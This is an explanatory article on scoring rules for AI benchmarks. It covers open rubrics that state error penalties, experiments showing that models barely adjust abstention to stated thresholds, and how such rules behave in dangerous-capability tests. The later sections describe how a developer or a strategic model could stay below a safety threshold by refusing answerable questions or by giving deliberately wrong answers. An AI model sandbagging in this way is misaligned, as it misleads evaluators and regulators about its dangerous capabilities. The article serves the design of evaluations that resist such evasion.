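Other researchers had already used error penalties, usually without mentioning them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which tell the model how the tester will score errors and abstentions. A prompt might ask the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

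They want the rule stated mainly because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to be suitably cautious. A model that guesses often scores best if the penalty is small, and one that often declines to answer scores best if it is large. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can adjust and do best under all of them. Kalai and colleagues also think developers are more likely to accept a stated threshold, even an arbitrary one, than an unexplained penalty. They want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, to adopt the rule, because a few extra tests of honesty would have little influence beside many that reward guessing.

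The group's later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), uses a rubric that gives partial credit for abstaining instead of subtracting points for errors. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer scores 0. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if *p* > *t*, so this is the earlier rule on a different scale, with *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

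The paper includes an experiment on four leading models of the time. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a record of a lecture by Kalai, names them as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the paper's code, the experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and several instructions about abstaining. All four models abstained more often when the prompt promised credit for abstaining.

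However, the models didn't abstain enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, each scored lower than a model that always abstains. Fewer than 75% of each model's answers must therefore have been right at the 75% threshold, and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold. This is a demanding test because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard.

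The researchers also tested whether open rubrics reward a model for becoming more careful. They asked each question twice and kept the first answer only if the model judged that its two answers agreed. Otherwise they recorded "I don't know". This check reduced both false answers and accuracy. According to Horokh and Rizzo, the check lowered the net score when the prompt did not state the scoring rule and raised it when the prompt did. A developer who used the check would therefore score lower on ordinary leaderboards and higher under an open rubric.

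### Whether models follow the stated rule

In other experiments, models responded much less to stated penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam and other benchmarks with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained. At penalties of 10 or more, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 91%. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51% at these penalties, but its decisions to answer or abstain matched the rule only 19% of the time. Explicitly instructing it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

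Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers when the model's stated confidence fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved every model's score under high penalties, so the stated confidence was informative, but the models had not acted on it. All ten still scored below zero because they were overconfident. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found similar behaviour in 11 models on mathematics, medicine and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when a mistake lost them 100 points.

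Wording may explain part of the disagreement with the *Nature* experiment, whose prompts described credit for abstaining rather than a penalty. Moon tested this kind of wording on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the prompts stated only the rule, and the others added an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain".

| Average abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
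|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect on abstention, but raising the threshold had almost none. Without the line, abstention even fell slightly as the threshold rose, although the rule calls for more abstention at higher thresholds. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. These models are far weaker than the leading ones, but the experiment shows that a tester can't tell from a high abstention rate alone whether a model followed a rubric. The tester would have to vary the threshold and see whether the answers change.

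Training has a more dependable effect than prompting. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems, each with a different penalty for errors. The scores in this table are calculated from their published rates.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
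| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each copy does best under the penalty it trained with. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 lost only one percentage point of accuracy and made just over half as many mistakes. But in a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a very high penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything.

Open rubrics are supposed to let one model adapt to every threshold, but this has proved harder to achieve. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on a mixture of penalties, it responded only weakly, though in the right direction, and did not match models trained on a single penalty.

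A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon used each model's own judgement of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer was right, then kept only the answers that met the threshold. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% kept 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers. The method has to be calibrated on questions that have known answers and resemble those in the test. At the 75% threshold, after calibration on one set of trivia questions, it scored worse on another set than always abstaining would have.

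### Adoption and objections

Some newer tests penalise errors without stating the rule. Horokh and Rizzo mention that Anthropic used a net score in 2026, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points per mistake, which sets the confidence threshold at 80%, without disclosing the penalty to them, because it aims to measure how often the products abstain as sold. This is a sensible way to measure what users receive, but it brings back the problem that open rubrics were meant to solve, because a product loses points if its developer chose a different level of caution.

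One objection is that no single penalty fits every question. A wrong birthday is usually harmless but could matter a great deal if a hospital uses it to identify a patient. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties based on real harm would be impractical, and they settle for stated thresholds that may be arbitrary. The researcher Wei Xing, quoted in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, objects that users want confident answers to any question and that guessing is cheaper for companies than careful checking. This is a good reason to doubt that developers will adopt the proposal willingly, but it isn't a flaw in the scoring rule itself.

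A more practical problem is that the rule treats every non-answer as a decision about confidence. Claude Fable 5's filter blocked at least 38% of GPQA Diamond. If a tester had scored those blocks as abstentions at a 90% threshold, the model would have received about 34 points out of 100 for questions it never answered. Testers should give credit for abstaining only when the model says it doesn't know.

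### When a low score is the favourable one

Error penalties work as intended only if the test-taker wants a high score. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score can suit the developer better, so giving non-answers a zero rewards withholding answers.

Suppose a model can answer 75 of 100 virology questions, and its developer must add safeguards if it scores 60 or more. If the model refuses 25 of the questions it could answer, it scores 50 and stays below the limit. Penalizing errors makes the problem worse. With a penalty of 3 points per error, replacing a right answer with a deliberately wrong one lowers the score by 4 points instead of 1, so the model needs fewer wrong answers to get below 60.

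To stop non-answers from lowering the score, the tester has to give them more credit. If a non-answer scores *v* and there is no penalty for errors, withholding an answer that has a chance *p* of being right changes the expected score by *v* − *p*. With *v* = 0.5, a model or developer seeking a low score still gains by withholding every answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. Only *v* = 1 removes the gain for all questions. The model in the example then scores 75 whether or not it refuses the 25 questions. Setting *v* = 1 amounts to using the cautious end of the worst-case range as the score.

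Economists reached a similar conclusion about sellers who stay silent. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie. If buyers take silence as a bad sign, all sellers except those with the worst products gain by disclosing their quality.

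Suppose five developers have models that would score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a test of dangerous abilities, and a regulator knows the five scores but not which model would get which. If no developer publishes, the regulator expects each model to score the average, 50. The developers with 10 and 30 do better by publishing, because their models would look safer. The average of the remaining three is 70, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That raises the average to 80, so the developer with 70 publishes. Only the developer with 90 is still silent, and the regulator can work out that model's score.

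### What the argument requires

The regulator can count a missing result against a developer only if it knows the result is missing. It may not know if developers can run a test privately and never mention it. For single questions, testers therefore have to publish coverage along with the score.

Silence reliably signals a bad result only if it is also always a choice. Suppose half of the developers at each score level have no result to publish, for reasons beyond their control, and the regulator can't tell them apart from those hiding one. Developers with scores of 10, 30 and 50 still publish if they can, but those with 70 and 90 now prefer not to. The average score in the silent group is about 59, so developers with 70 and 90 look safer than they are. On a test, network faults and missing file support can similarly leave gaps that look the same as deliberate ones, so testers should repeat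 the unanswered questions before drawing conclusions from them.

For a scoring rule to work, publishing the answers must also do little harm. A correct answer to a question about making a virus more dangerous is hazardous, so a developer has a good reason to keep it from the public. A trusted evaluator can solve this by grading the answers in private and publishing only the score.

The assumption that nobody can lie is the condition that fits AI tests least well. A seller with a certificate can only show it or hide it, but a model can also give a wrong answer on purpose. Counting a refusal as a success removes the benefit of refusing, but a model can still hide a capability just as effectively by giving false answers. The rule may even push a strategic model from refusals towards wrong answers, which are harder to detect, so it has to be combined with other checks for sandbagging.

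### Justified refusals

The strongest objection to counting refusals as correct answers is that it penalises safe behaviour. A weak model that refused every question about weapons would score 100% and look more dangerous than a capable model that tried every question and got 80% right. Developers could lower their scores by training models to refuse less, which would make the released models less safe.

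Most of this problem disappears if the rule applies to the evidence a developer supplies rather than to the released model. The developer can keep the refusals in the product and give evaluators a helpful-only version. Evaluators then count an unanswered question as a success only if the helpful-only version left it unanswered. A separate measure of harm per request still gives the released model credit for its refusals. If a small developer cannot afford a helpful-only version, an inconclusive result is fairer than a finding that its model is dangerous.

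### Whom the rule would influence

A developer can read a published rule, see that missing answers will count against it, and decide to provide better evidence. It also has something to gain, such as permission to release a model. These circumstances are close to the ones Grossman and Milgrom considered.

There is much less reason to expect a model to respond. It would have to be trying to score well, interpret the rule correctly and adjust its answers to it. Many of the models that Wang, Mohamadi and Moon tested failed to adjust even to simple penalties stated in the prompt. Training changed behaviour more, but training a model to score well on a test of dangerous abilities would defeat the purpose of the test. None of these experiments included a rule that counts unanswered questions as successes, so it is unknown how leading models would react to one.

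The rule can still be useful if models ignore it, because it stops readers from mistaking refusals for inability. The tester doesn't need to state it in the prompt for that purpose. An open rubric works only if the model sees it, but in a dangerous-capability test, seeing it could help a strategic model by showing that wrong answers would serve it better than refusals.
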